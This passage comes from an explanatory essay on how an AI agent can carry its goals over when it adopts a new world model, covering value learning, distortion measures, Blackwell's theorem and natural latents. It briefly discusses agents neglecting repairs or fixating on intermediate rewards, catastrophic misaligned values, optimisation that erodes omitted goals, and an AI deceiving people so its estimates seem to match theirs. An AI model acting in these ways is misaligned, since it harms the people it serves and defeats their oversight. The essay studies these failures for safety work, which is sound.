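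| Utility of new places 1 to 5 | Lowest rate in bits | Fits the two known cases? | Fits the history? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.72 | Yes | Yes |
| 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.72 | Yes | Yes |
| 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.97 | Yes | Yes |
| 0, 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0.97 | Yes | No |
| 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.72 | No | No |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | No | Yes |

The history rules out only one of the eight utility functions that fit the known cases, and it doesn't distinguish between the two that need the fewest bits. It also fits an agent with no preferences, because every policy is optimal for such an agent.

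Wentworth argues that the gap would remain even for a perfectly rational agent. Someone can value the happiness of people they will never affect, but their choices don't depend on it and so can't reveal it. Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, adds that theorems that derive a unique utility function from choices need far more choices than anyone makes. Savage's theorem, for example, requires preferences between all possible ways of assigning outcomes to states, including nonsensical ones. He also cites a result by Stuart Armstrong that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem. A learner can easily end up with the right utility function multiplied by −1, because good choices for one goal can also be explained as terrible choices for the opposite goal.

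Past choices have another weakness in an ontological crisis, because the agent made them using the old model. A greenhouse agent that didn't know leaks existed never took precautions against them. A learner that ignores the agent's beliefs at the time will conclude that the agent doesn't mind leaks.

*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) proposes using the links between values to learn more from a limited sample of behaviour. People value many things because those things lead to others they value, so knowing some of a person's values helps to infer the rest. If the greenhouse agent is known to value its crop, and the new model predicts that leaks destroy crops, the agent can work out that leaks are bad even if it has never chosen to avoid one. It still has to find "crop" in the new model, but that is probably easier than finding a value for every state.

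### Predictions first, value second

Another approach is to use predictions to find the first map and value to compress it. The agent finds $\phi_0$ with de Blanc's method or with a predictive distortion that keeps the old states' forecasts fixed. It then uses $\phi_0$ to translate the utility function and merges states that have equal translated utility. This isn't circular, because the first step doesn't use the utility function.

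This works well for de Blanc's corridor, where it gives the 0.72-bit bridge that sends the agent to the right end. But the second step can only save space, so if the first bridge confuses two states that differ in value, the compression treats them as equal.

In the greenhouse, if both the weather and leaks last until tomorrow, the first step picks the weather bridge. This discards the leak, which predicts little, and gives every new state a utility of −1. Compressing by value then discards the weather too, because it makes no difference to these utilities. All eight new states merge, and the rate falls from 2 bits to zero.

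A 2013 reply to de Blanc's paper argues that evidence for a new model usually suggests how it relates to the old one. Special relativity limited relative velocities to the speed of light, but it also gave rules for combining them and for how acceleration changes them. The reply therefore treats $\phi$ as given. This is reasonable where a new theory explains why the old one worked, as relativity does at low speeds, but it helps less with states the old theory never described.

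A review of Wentworth's essay puts the choice of bridge even earlier. The designer writes an old model that fixes the states and their rewards but deliberately leaves some of the transition probabilities open. Whoever writes the hypotheses the agent can later adopt must give each one a map back to this model, so the agent always has a utility function. The review lists as an open question what to do about hypotheses that no observation can tell apart but whose maps may differ.

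### A prior over utility functions

The agent can keep several candidate utility functions and learn which is right, instead of looking for one translated utility. Dewey (2011) proposes such agents in *Learning What to Value* and calls them value learners. A value learner starts with a prior, a probability for each possible utility function, and updates it using whatever its designers have told it to count as evidence. It then chooses the actions with the highest expected utility over all the candidates.

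Dewey's utility functions score whole histories of actions and observations. If the candidates $U_1, U_2, \dots$ score new states instead, the agent can use the average

$$\bar{U}(x) = \sum_i P(U_i \mid \text{evidence})\, U_i(x)$$

as the utility of a new state before it has chosen a bridge. Setting $d(x,z) = |\bar{U}(x) - U(z)|$ then gives an ordinary distortion measure, a fixed table of numbers, and the circle is gone.

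What replaces it is the prior. By Bayes' rule, for two candidates $A$ and $B$ and evidence $E$,

$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(B \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid B)} \cdot \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}.$$

If both candidates predict the evidence equally well, the first factor on the right is 1, and such evidence never changes their relative probability. In the corridor, let the candidates be "only the right end is good" and "everywhere except the left end is good", with equal probability. The inner places then have an average utility of 0.5. Since every old place is worth either 0 or 1, each inner place has a distortion of 0.5 wherever the bridge sends it. The measure is well defined but doesn't favor any destination for the inner places. If one candidate had even slightly more prior probability, minimizing distortion would send every inner place to an old place with the value that candidate assigns to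 it.

### The staircase

The 2013 reply's main objection is that $U(\phi(x))$ probably isn't the utility function the agent wants, even with a good bridge. Suppose the world is a line with ten positions, numbered 0 to 9, and the agent wants to get as far along it as possible, so $U(z) = z$. It then learns that the line really has 100 positions, numbered 0 to 99. The obvious bridge is $\phi(x) = \lfloor x/10 \rfloor$, which divides by ten and rounds down. The translated utility rises only at every tenth position, so moving from 89 to 90 gains a full unit, but the agent has no reason to go on from 90 to 99.

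Engineers call this aliasing, when coarse samples of a smooth signal introduce patterns that weren't in the original. They can remove it by filtering out high frequencies, but only if the states fit naturally into ordinary space, and the states of a world model often don't. The reply therefore proposes a Bayesian version. The agent starts with a prior over all utility functions on the new states, and picks the most probable one whose average over each group of new states equals the old utility:

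$$\frac{1}{|\phi^{-1}(z)|}\sum_{x:\,\phi(x)=z} U'(x) = U(z).$$

Here $\phi^{-1}(z)$ is the set of new states that the bridge sends to $z$.

The reply's smooth utility for this example, $x/10$, doesn't quite meet the condition because its average over each group is 0.45 too high. Subtracting 0.45 gives $(x - 4.5)/10$, which meets the condition exactly and leads to the same choices.

The staircase also meets the condition. Ten conditions on 100 unknown utilities leave 90 degrees of freedom, which only the prior can fix. A prior that penalises curvature selects $(x-4.5)/10$, the only straight line with the right averages. A prior that penalises differences between neighbouring positions selects a curve that flattens near both ends. Both priors favour smoothness, but they give different values to the last few steps.

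One answer to the objection is that de Blanc's bridge can be random, so the translated utility can change gradually if the probabilities do. In this example, each new position could divide its probability between two neighbouring old positions so that the average utility is $x/11$. That average rises steadily from 0 to 9 and ranks all options, including gambles, as $x/10$ does. A random bridge can't reproduce $(x-4.5)/10$, because that is below 0 at the first five positions and above 9 at the last five.

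A random bridge can therefore remove the staircase. But de Blanc's formula doesn't use the utilities or select for bridges that do this, so the preference for a smooth result still has to come from a person.

### Preferences about preferences

The reply gives three examples of "meta-preferences", its name for the considerations that should shape the prior. Smoothness means that if the agent's actions easily lead from one state to another, the two should have similar utilities. Symmetry means that if a rearrangement of the states is compatible with the effects of the agent's actions, it should leave the utilities unchanged. Simplicity favours utility functions that a short, fast program can compute.

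These do remove the circularity if the bridge is already given. With the bridge $\lfloor x/10 \rfloor$ and the utility $(x-4.5)/10$, the average value distortion is 0.25. The trivial bridge, which sends all 100 positions to old position 4, no longer gets a perfect score, because its distortion is about 2.5.

If the agent can choose the bridge as well, the problem returns. Suppose the bridge sends every position to old position 4. The condition then requires only that the 100 new utilities average 4, and setting all of them to 4 satisfies it with zero distortion. A constant utility is also as smooth, symmetric and simple as a utility can be, so all three meta-preferences favour an agent that doesn't care about anything. Only the conditions that come through the bridge counteract them. A preference for symmetry can even work against a legitimate goal. The corridor looks the same in a mirror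 if we also exchange the two actions, so a strong preference for symmetry would make both ends equally valuable.

Meta-preferences also need a source. The reply gives the example of a robot that is risk-averse about one resource and then discovers another. The robot will be cautious about the new resource only if it has a meta-preference to be cautious or learns that it can exchange one resource for the other, and no level of caution is predetermined as the right one. According to the reply, the designer has to provide a good utility function and good meta-preferences, where "good" also means morally good.

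The reply's author applies this to himself. He first says that evolution gave him a liking for sugar and a fear of spiders, but no adequate way to translate them into quantum wave functions. He then corrects himself, saying that he does know how to translate them, but that the translation is still wrong according to his meta-meta-preferences. A comment on the forum post *A theory of human values* concludes that, in practice, one has to hand control at some point to a framework or procedure of reflection specified in advance.

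In a comment on Wentworth's essay, Demski argues that designers shouldn't impose a general rule for matching two models, because how to handle a mismatch depends on the preferences of the person being helped. His own essay gives the example of a community whose morality rests on keeping the ghosts of its ancestors happy. If its members learn that ghosts don't exist, they could keep their other values and drop the explanation, give up everything they had justified by ghosts, or try to work out what they would have valued anyway. Demski thinks they might not trust their own first reaction and would want help thinking it through.

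He also proposes a test that doesn't need a translation. Suppose people want to cure depression and think of it as a single hidden condition, while an AI's model contains only a set of problems that reinforce one another. One can ask whether people, by their own standards, believe that the AI's estimates track depression, without asking which of the AI's variables is depression. They might reasonably trust its estimates more than their own, as they would trust an outstanding psychiatrist's. The test uses a judgement made in the old model, where the utilities are defined. It wouldn't be enough for the AI's estimates to match what people think, because an AI could make them match by deceiving people.

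Wentworth replies that a general way to match models probably does exist, provided that it can report an error when an old concept corresponds to nothing, as with ghosts. Rate-distortion theory can report such errors to some extent. If the designer sets a limit on distortion, there may be no bridge that meets it, and the agent can then stop and ask, whereas if distortion is only a weighted penalty, the minimisation always returns some bridge, however bad. But the limit is useful as a warning only if the utilities of the new states come from a source other than the bridge, because otherwise the distortion is zero and the agent is never warned.

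## Third view: protect many possible values and many possible situations

Someone who can't say what each new state is worth may still rule some answers out. A greenhouse designer might be sure that leaks are bad but unsure whether the weather matters. The designer can list the utility functions that might be right and look for a bridge that works reasonably well for all of them. This takes less knowledge than value distortion, which needs a single utility function, and it gives the designer a reason to drop some predictive detail.

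### The largest disagreement

Let $\mathcal{U}$ be the class of candidate utility functions, where each candidate $u$ gives a number to every outcome $y$. As before, $p(y \mid x)$ is the new model's forecast from new state $x$, and $q(y \mid z)$ is the old model's forecast from old state $z$. The distortion is the largest difference in expected utility between the two forecasts under any candidate:

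$$d_{\mathcal{U}}(x,z) = \max_{u \in \mathcal{U}} \Big| \sum_y u(y)\,\big(p(y \mid x) - q(y \mid z)\big) \Big|.$$

Adding a candidate can raise this number but never lower it, so a larger class asks the bridge to keep at least as much. If the class contains one utility function, $d_{\mathcal{U}}$ is the error in expected utility, which is value distortion. If it contains every function with values between 0 and 1, the largest disagreement comes from the function that gives 1 to each outcome that is likelier under $p$ and 0 to the rest. The distortion is then

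$$d_{\mathcal{U}}(x,z) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_y \big| p(y \mid x) - q(y \mid z) \big|.$$

This is the total variation distance between the forecasts. It contains no utilities, so it is a purely predictive measure. The size of the class therefore determines where the measure falls between value distortion and predictive distortion. Total variation never exceeds 1, so it also avoids the infinite penalties of the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

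An intermediate option is to require the utilities to be smooth. Rosas, whose Bellman-compatible distortion also takes a maximum over a class of functions, notes that limiting how fast the functions change between nearby states gives the Wasserstein distance. In the corridor, suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1 and change by at most 0.25 per step. Merging the two ends then has a distortion of 1 and merging neighbours only 0.25, whereas total variation gives 1 for both. But this class excludes the agent's actual goal, which jumps from 0 to 1 at the last step. Raising the limit to 1 per step would include that goal, but it would also put every pair of places back at distance 1.

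In the greenhouse, the outcomes are the eight new states, and each old state stands for one of the most likely new states in its group. When all utilities are allowed, any two distinct states are at distance 1, so the average distortion is the share of cases in which the old state stands for the wrong new one. The weather bridge is wrong only when there is a leak, which is 1% of cases. The mixed bridge is wrong in 25.5% of cases, mostly because it doesn't separate type 3 weather from type 4, and the leak-only bridge is wrong in 75%.

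The wide class therefore favours the weather bridge, as measuring lost information did. For the mixed bridge, the utility function that makes the error this large assigns 0 to the four new states that the old ones stand for and 1 to the other four. Hardly anyone would hold such values, but using the wide class means protecting them as much as a dislike of leaks.

### Hedging with a prior

A prior can give implausible candidates less weight. Suppose that with probability $q$ only the leak matters, as in the original example. Otherwise, type 3 weather is worth 10 units and nothing else counts. The table gives the mean squared utility error under each candidate. Each old state again takes the average utility of its group. The bridge in the last row is new and records only whether there is a leak and whether the weather is type 3.

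| Bridge | Old states used | Rate in bits | Error if only the leak matters | Error if only type 3 weather matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather only | 4 | 2.000 | 99 | 0 |
| Mixed | 4 | 1.566 | 0 | 12.56 |
| Leak only | 2 | 0.081 | 0 | 18.75 |
| Leak, and whether type 3 | 4 | 0.892 | 0 | 0 |

The expected error is $99q$ for the weather bridge and $12.56(1-q)$ for the mixed one, so the mixed bridge is better once $q$ exceeds about 11%. The new bridge is better than both at any $q$ strictly between 0 and 1. A list of candidates can thus be used to find which distinctions could matter, as well as to rank existing bridges. Here there are only two such distinctions, and four old states can hold both.

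This method averages the candidates' errors, while the value learner described earlier averages their utilities and then measures the error. Averaging the utilities first changes the expected errors to $99q^2$ and $12.56(1-q)^2$ and raises the threshold to about 26%. The difference can be larger. Suppose the corridor agent thinks it equally likely that only the left end is good or that only the right end is. The average utility is then 0.5 at both ends, so a bridge can merge them without error, even though each candidate alone requires keeping them separate. Merging the ends does no harm if the agent will never learn which candidate is right, because only the average affects its choices, but an agent that might find out later will need to tell the ends apart.

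Both methods also need a common scale. Multiplying a utility function by a positive number leaves its preferences unchanged, but it changes the errors and therefore the threshold. The table uses ranges of 100 and 10 units. The mixed bridge would be better only above 93% if both candidates had the same range, and above 40% if they had the same variance. The preferences themselves don't favour any of these conventions. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, assume a calibrated scale for their finite model, with 0 as the worst imaginable outcome and 1 as the best, so that they can compare two value functions directly. The class of all utilities between 0 and 1 also fixes a scale, on which even the worst disaster can count for no more than 1.

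### When every goal favours the same bridge

A choice between two bridges needs neither a prior nor a scale if one of them is at least as good as the other for every goal. The statistician David Blackwell worked out the conditions for this in the early 1950s. *Natural Abstraction* (2023), a post by the user paulom on the AI Alignment Forum, applies his theorem to the question of when different utility functions favour keeping the same information. In the post, an encoder turns the state of the environment into one of a limited number of signals. An agent sees only the signal and chooses an action, and the agent's utility depends on both the state and the action. The encoder corresponds to a bridge and the signals to old states.

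For two encoders $A$ and $B$, Blackwell's theorem says that these statements are equivalent:

1. $B$ is a garbling of $A$, meaning that someone who sees only $A$'s signal can produce $B$'s signal from it, possibly with some added randomness.
2. Any dependence of actions on states that an agent can achieve with $B$, it can also achieve with $A$.
3. For every set of actions and every utility function, the best policy with $A$ does at least as well as the best policy with $B$.

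If $B$ is a garbling of $A$, an agent with $A$ can garble the signal and then follow any policy meant for $B$, so (1) implies (2). To show that (2) implies (1), let the actions be $B$'s signals. An agent that can reproduce $B$'s behaviour with $A$ is then garbling $A$ into $B$. Having more options never hurts, so (2) implies (3). To show that (3) implies (2), suppose that $B$ allows some behaviour that $A$ doesn't. The behaviours available with $A$ form a closed convex set, so a plane separates that set from the extra behaviour. The direction perpendicular to the plane defines a utility function for which $B$ is better, which contradicts (3).

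In the greenhouse, merging the mixed bridge's three old states without a leak produces the leak-only bridge. The mixed bridge is therefore at least as good for every goal, and its only disadvantage is its size. The theorem doesn't rank the weather bridge against either of them. The weather bridge carries far more information than the leak-only one, but the weather doesn't reveal whether there is a leak. The post notes that, for deterministic encoders, $A$ beats $B$ for every goal only if $A$'s groups subdivide $B$'s. The theorem therefore never ranks two different groupings with the same number of signals, and this is the usual situation when the size of the old model is fixed.

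Different goals more often share a best encoding if the world limits what goals can be about. The post adds a set of outcomes that depend on the state and the action, and allows utility functions to score only outcomes. In one example, the environment has a property with four possible values and another with five. To reach any chosen outcome, the agent must pick an action that matches the current value of one of the properties, but even a correct match to the four-valued property fails 1% of the time. Four signals can't separate five values, so with four signals it is best for every goal to encode the four-valued property, which gives a 99% success rate. With five signals, it is best for every goal to encode the five-valued property, which never fails. The two encodings have no information in common, so an old model with one more state could require a completely different bridge. In another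 example, all goals share a best encoding when there are 4 or 14 signals, but not when there are 5 to 13.

When goals disagree, one could count how many of them each encoder serves better. The post shows that this can produce a cycle, where $A$ scores higher than $B$ under most goals, $B$ higher than $C$ under most, and $C$ higher than $A$ under most. Ranking encoders by their average value under a prior avoids such cycles. If the prior treats some outcomes as interchangeable, and exchanging them turns everything $B$ can achieve into something $A$ can achieve, then $A$'s expected value is at least as high as $B$'s. But in the greenhouse, a prior that treats every difference between states alike gives no special importance to leaks.

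*Natural Abstraction* calls these results a weak form of agreement, because the author built the example environments to produce it, and whether realistic environments also do so is an open question. The setting has no measure of similarity between states and no limit on computation, and it assumes that the agent always finds the best policy. Like the information bottleneck, it also ignores how the signals are labelled, although the labelling matters for a bridge. A later post, *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, makes the more modest claim that different systems often arrive at the same abstractions under similar pressures and in similar environments, and warns that changes in architecture or training could undo this.

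### Tasks that ignore the same differences

Specifying which differences don't matter may be easier than listing the goals that might matter. Dubois, Ullrich and colleagues (2021), in *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction*, start from a rule that says which inputs are equivalent, such as two photographs that differ only in brightness. They consider every prediction task whose answer has the same probabilities for equivalent inputs. They define the distortion as the largest increase in logarithmic loss, over all these tasks, when a predictor sees the compressed input $Z$ instead of the original $X$.

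It isn't necessary to check every task, because one of them is always the hardest. This is to say which group of equivalent inputs $X$ belongs to. If $M(X)$ is the group, the distortion equals $H(M(X) \mid Z)$, the uncertainty about the group that remains after seeing $Z$. The lowest rate that keeps the distortion to $\delta$ or less is

$$R(\delta) = H(M(X)) - \delta,$$

or zero if $\delta$ is larger than $H(M(X))$. For 100 fair coin flips where the order doesn't matter, the group is the number of heads. That takes about 4.4 bits, compared with 100 for the full sequence.

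The table applies this distortion to the greenhouse for tasks that concern the current state.

| What the tasks ignore | Weather only | Mixed | Leak only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.081 | 0.515 | 2.000 |
| The difference between types 3 and 4 | 0.081 | 0.015 | 1.500 |
| All weather | 0.081 | 0 | 0 |

The first row shows the information lost about the state, which favours the weather bridge. If we know that types 3 and 4 are interchangeable, that is enough to favour the mixed bridge instead, even if we aren't told that leaks are bad.

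Dubois and colleagues also tested the idea on images. They built a compressor from CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and text, which in effect treats an image and its caption as equivalent. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the compressor needed about 1,350 bits per image, while JPEG needed about 1.5 million. A classifier that used the compressed images was right 76.3% of the time, compared with 76.1% for a model that used the originals. On images of biological tissue, accuracy was 80.9% with the compressed images and 82.6% with the originals.

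The rate depended heavily on the choice of equivalences. For handwritten digits, three sets of equivalences that all preserved the digit led to rates of 185, 79 and 5.7 bits, compared with the 3.3 bits needed to name the digit.

Dubois and colleagues warn that the compressor permanently loses whatever the chosen tasks don't need. A code that keeps only what a caption would include may be useless for tracing the outlines of objects. They suggest keeping one original copy. An agent in an ontological crisis can similarly keep its new model and choose another bridge when it learns more about its goals, as long as it still notices that the old bridge leaves something out.

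### When the agent changes which states occur

The averages so far use a fixed source distribution, but an agent that acts on its translated utility can change that distribution. Under the weather bridge, every state is worth −1, so the agent gains nothing by repairing a leak. If repairs take any effort, it stops making them, and leaks become more common.

Suppose that leaks rise from 1% to 50% while the bridge still assumes an average cost of 1. The translated utility is off by 99 half of the time and by 1 the other half, so the mean squared error rises from 99 to

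$$\frac{99^2 + 1^2}{2} = 4{,}901.$$

Updating the average cost to 50 would reduce the error to 2,500, and no bridge that merges leaking and sound greenhouses can do better. The mixed and leak-only bridges still have no error. All the new states in each of their groups have the same utility, so it doesn't matter how often each one occurs.

A much smaller error can also shift the distribution a long way. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent reaches a very valuable state only occasionally, by way of an intermediate one. If the reward function it learns from gives even a small reward to the intermediate state, its best policy is to stay there and never collect the large reward. The right policy passes straight through that state, so an average based on that policy would give the error little weight.

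Cross and colleagues ask how accurate an agent's values must be to survive unlimited optimisation. In their finite model, people and the agent each give every state a value between 0 and 1, and a training process ensures that they disagree on at most a share $\beta$ of the states. They call the agent's values catastrophic if the expected human value falls to its minimum as the agent's power grows. If people give no state a value of 1, catastrophic values can satisfy the limit on disagreement whenever $\beta$ is large enough to allow one wrong state. In their example, an agent controls a railway junction with four settings. It agrees with people on three of them but gives the highest value to the fourth, in which two trains collide. The theorem shows that such values are possible but doesn't establish how likely they are.

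A bridge protects somewhat against this, because it can't assign a new state a higher utility than the best old state has. In the corridor, one wrongly mapped place can make two places equally good or leave the agent indifferent, but it takes two errors to make the agent prefer the wrong place. This agrees with another of their theorems, under which catastrophe requires more errors when people value more states as perfect.

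### Goals that leave something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) explain why things a goal omits often get worse instead of changing at random. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but resources are limited. A robot maximises a goal that mentions only some of these attributes. If the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there, because otherwise the robot could lower one further and use the freed resources to raise an attribute its goal mentions.

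Their main example is a system that recommends online content. The designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The system's goal includes only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose these two start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each, the two in each pair change together, and none can fall below zero. Total utility, the sum of the four amounts, rises from 16 to 20 as the system corrects the initial imbalance, then falls to 14.1 as diversity and well-being go to zero. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that nobody can locate such a turning point in advance, and concludes that how hard a general-purpose system optimises must be limited.

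Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also state that, for the loss to have no limit, the feasible states at or above any given level of utility must form a bounded set, and the omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. This can happen when each further increase in any attribute adds less utility, or requires more resources, than the one before.

They consider two remedies. In the first, the robot keeps the omitted attributes at their current levels, so any gain in its goal is a real gain. In the second, the person regularly revises the goal to include the attributes that currently give the most utility for the resources they use. Small changes then lead to real improvements, provided the robot doesn't waste resources. For an agent with a bridge, the second remedy amounts to choosing a new bridge as the source distribution changes.

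Cross and colleagues report Neth's (2026) criticism that a goal can also be too simple without omitting any attribute. Many bridges simplify in this way, blurring differences instead of removing a whole attribute. Cross and colleagues find conditions under which goals that respond to every attribute can still be catastrophic.

### Average or worst case

A designer who can't predict how the distribution will change can limit the distortion in every state instead of the average distortion. The largest distortion in any state is also the highest average that any source distribution could produce, so this limit covers a class of situations just as $d_{\mathcal{U}}$ covers a class of values. The table combines the two choices for the greenhouse. It rescales the leak utility to run from 0 to 1 and again lets each old state stand for a single new one.

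| Bridge | Leak utility, average | Leak utility, worst state | All utilities, average | All utilities, worst state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather only | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Mixed | 0 | 0 | 0.255 | 1 |
| Leak only | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |

The last column doesn't help in choosing a bridge, because any bridge that merges two states gets the worst possible score. Protecting every value in every situation would require a bridge that loses nothing, and the old model is too small for that. Under a worst-case limit, a state that never occurs can also rule out an otherwise good bridge, as it can under de Blanc's formula.

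For a single utility function, worst-case protection can take very few bits, because the rate is an average and rare states add little to it. A bridge that treats the greenhouse as always sound has an average error of $0.01 \times 100 = 1$ unit. Limiting the error to 1 unit in every state requires the bridge to distinguish leaks, which takes at most 0.081 bits. For the leak with a probability of one in a million, it takes about 0.00002 bits.

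Distinctions between rare cases can add much more to the number of old states and to the description length than to the rate. Suppose there are a thousand kinds of fault, each with a probability of one in a million and its own consequences, and no two occur together. Keeping them all apart adds only about 0.02 bits to the rate, but it takes a thousand extra old states, and the description of the bridge has to cover every fault.

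A compromise is to limit how much the distribution can change. If no state becomes more than $c$ times as likely as before, the average distortion can't exceed its average over the worst $1/c$ of cases. For the weather bridge and $c = 50$, the worst 2% of cases are half leaks and half sound greenhouses, which again gives 4,901.

An agent's design can enforce such a limit. Cross and colleagues recommend designs that limit optimisation, such as Taylor's quantilizer (2016), which picks at random from the top fraction of the available actions instead of always taking the best one. If it draws from the top 2% of the actions in some ordinary mix, no action, and therefore no state, becomes more than 50 times as likely as it is under that mix.

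In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) also favour limiting the agent. They measure how many bits a designer's stated reward function carries about the true one, which differs from the rate of a bridge. Under their conditions, a very capable agent that pursues a fixed goal about outcomes is safe only if this number is impractically large. A random policy is harmless in their model because it lacks the competence to do serious damage. Limiting capability to the right degree avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable results.

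Limiting the agent still requires a good estimate of how often each state occurs under ordinary actions. If leaks actually occur 2% of the time, a fifty-fold increase could make every greenhouse leak, and the mean squared error would be 9,801.

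## Fourth view: let the structure of the world pick out the concepts

Every approach so far needs a person to supply something, such as a utility function, a list of goals that might matter, or an estimate of how often each state occurs. Wentworth hopes that much of this is unnecessary because the structure of the world makes certain concepts likely to appear in any good model. If nearly every good model of the world contains temperature, an agent that adopts a richer model will find temperature there too. The designer would only have to locate it, and nobody would need to choose a distortion measure.

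### What matters far away

Wentworth's starting point, in *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, is that useful concepts keep the details that affect distant things. When someone types "4+3" into a computer, the exact voltages in the processor make no difference more than a few microns away, except through the numbers that the circuits pass on. An astronomer predicting the sun's path can treat other stars as points, because at that distance only their total mass and position count. If $X$ is one part of the world and $X_{\text{far}}$ is everything that isn't near it, a summary $f(X)$ must satisfy

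$$P(X_{\text{far}} \mid f(X)) = P(X_{\text{far}} \mid X).$$

This amounts to zero predictive distortion, with the distant parts of the world as the relevant variable $Y$. Somebody still has to decide what counts as near, and Wentworth leaves that to the application.

Wentworth later argued that as information passes along a chain of neighbouring parts, all of it is eventually either lost or perfectly preserved. In *Natural Abstractions*, a long review of his research, Erik, Leon and Lawrence (2023) wrote out the first full proof of the theorem behind this claim. They think the theorem shows less than he suggests. They object that such results concern infinite distances, while most useful concepts apply at moderate ones. For example, the speed of a spinning gear matters to someone a few feet away but not to anyone in another galaxy. Wentworth and his colleague David Lorell have since developed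 a theory for finite systems, and in *Natural Latents: The Math* they describe its handling of approximation as a major piece that was previously missing.

### Two agents with the same predictions

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who observe two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$. These could be two separate regions of a gas. Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities of everything they might observe there, but they may explain it with different latent variables. To apply this to a bridge, we can treat Alice's model as the old one and Bob's as the new one. The theory uses two properties of a latent variable $\Lambda$:

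- **Mediation:** $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given $\Lambda$, so $\Lambda$ accounts for everything the two parts have in common.
- **Redundancy:** either part alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$, so $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$.

A natural latent has both properties. Temperature is the standard example. Any sizeable region of a gas in equilibrium is enough to determine the temperature almost exactly, and given the temperature, the detailed motions in one region provide almost no information about those in a distant one.

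The main theorem is that if $\Lambda$ mediates and $\Lambda'$ is redundant, then $\Lambda$ determines $\Lambda'$. Wentworth and Lorell's intuition is that information can get from one part to the other only through $\Lambda$, so anything that both parts reveal must be contained in $\Lambda$. The exact case has a short proof. Given a value of $\Lambda$, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are too. Both equal $\Lambda'$, so $\Lambda'$ is independent of itself, which is possible only if it is constant. Each value of $\Lambda$ therefore allows only one value of $\Lambda'$.

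If Alice's concept is a natural latent, any latent variables that Bob uses to explain the connection between the two parts will therefore determine it. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that Alice has no such guarantee if her latent variable mediates but isn't redundant. Bob could use $X_1$ as his latent variable, because $X_1$ and $X_2$ are trivially independent given $X_1$. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's concept must then be a function of $X_1$. Bob could also use $X_2$, so her concept must be a function of $X_2$ as well.

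Two natural latents for the same parts determine each other. An exact natural latent also has the lowest entropy of any mediator, equal to the mutual information $I(X_1;X_2)$. It preserves every prediction about one part that can be made from the other, at the lowest possible rate.

### Errors in bits

Wentworth and Lorell allow both properties to hold only approximately. The mediation error $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ is the information that the two parts still give about each other once $\Lambda$ is fixed. The redundancy error $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ is a limit on the uncertainty about $\Lambda'$ that remains after seeing either part alone. For two parts, the theorem becomes

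$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le \epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\epsilon_{\text{red}}.$$

In the worked example, Carol has a coin with an unknown bias, and every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, because the flips are independent given the bias. The median of the first batch is only approximately redundant, because a nearly fair coin can land mostly heads in one batch and mostly tails in the other. After seeing the second batch, Carol has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median. The theorem therefore guarantees that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits.

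Wentworth and Lorell leave a tighter limit of 0.058 bits as an exercise. It holds because, once the bias is known, the second batch adds no information about the first median. Knowing the bias therefore leaves no more uncertainty about that median than knowing the second batch does.

The example resembles an ontological crisis in which an agent's old model has only two kinds of coin, and its new model has exact biases. The translation is doubtful only for coins that are nearly fair. A finer old concept is harder to translate. If the old model instead recorded which quarter of the range the share of heads falls in, the concept would contain 2 bits instead of 1, but the error would rise to about 0.16 bits. (This is a rough calculation that adds up the doubtful cases near each of the three boundaries.)

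### What this gives a bridge

Redundancy also shows how to build the bridge. The value $z$ of the old concept is a function of observations that both models describe, and the new model gives the probability of those observations from each new state $x$. The bridge is therefore

$$\phi(z \mid x) = P_{\text{new}}\big(f_1(X_1) = z \mid x\big).$$

For a concept that passes the test, this map is nearly deterministic, and the theorem bounds its error without a utility function. Unlike the information bottleneck, the map also preserves the labels of the old states, because swapping two of them would imply the wrong observations.

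A limit on lost value follows anyway. If the new state leaves an average of $\epsilon$ bits of uncertainty about the old concept, a standard inequality shows that the best guess is wrong at most $\epsilon/2$ of the time. If utility depends only on that concept and has a range of $R$, the average error in utility is at most $R\epsilon/2$. For 0.058 bits and a range of 100 units, the limit is 2.9 units. Like the guarantee for predictive distortion, this limit is weak for rare disasters.

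Suppose the agent in the corridor takes two sensor readings before it moves, and both models give probability 0.2 to seeing each end and 0.6 to seeing neither. The two readings are always the same, so what the agent sees is an exact natural latent. The new right end must then map to the old right end, and the agent's goal carries over without anyone saying that it matters. The theory doesn't settle how to divide the three inner places between old places 2 and 3, because only a record that includes steps distinguishes them, and the two models give such records different probabilities.

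Even where the theorem applies, the map may be impractical to compute. Erik and colleagues point out that information theory doesn't account for how a model represents what it knows. For example, cryptographers use functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, so the output can contain all the information in the input and still be useless to someone who needs the input.

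### When the models disagree

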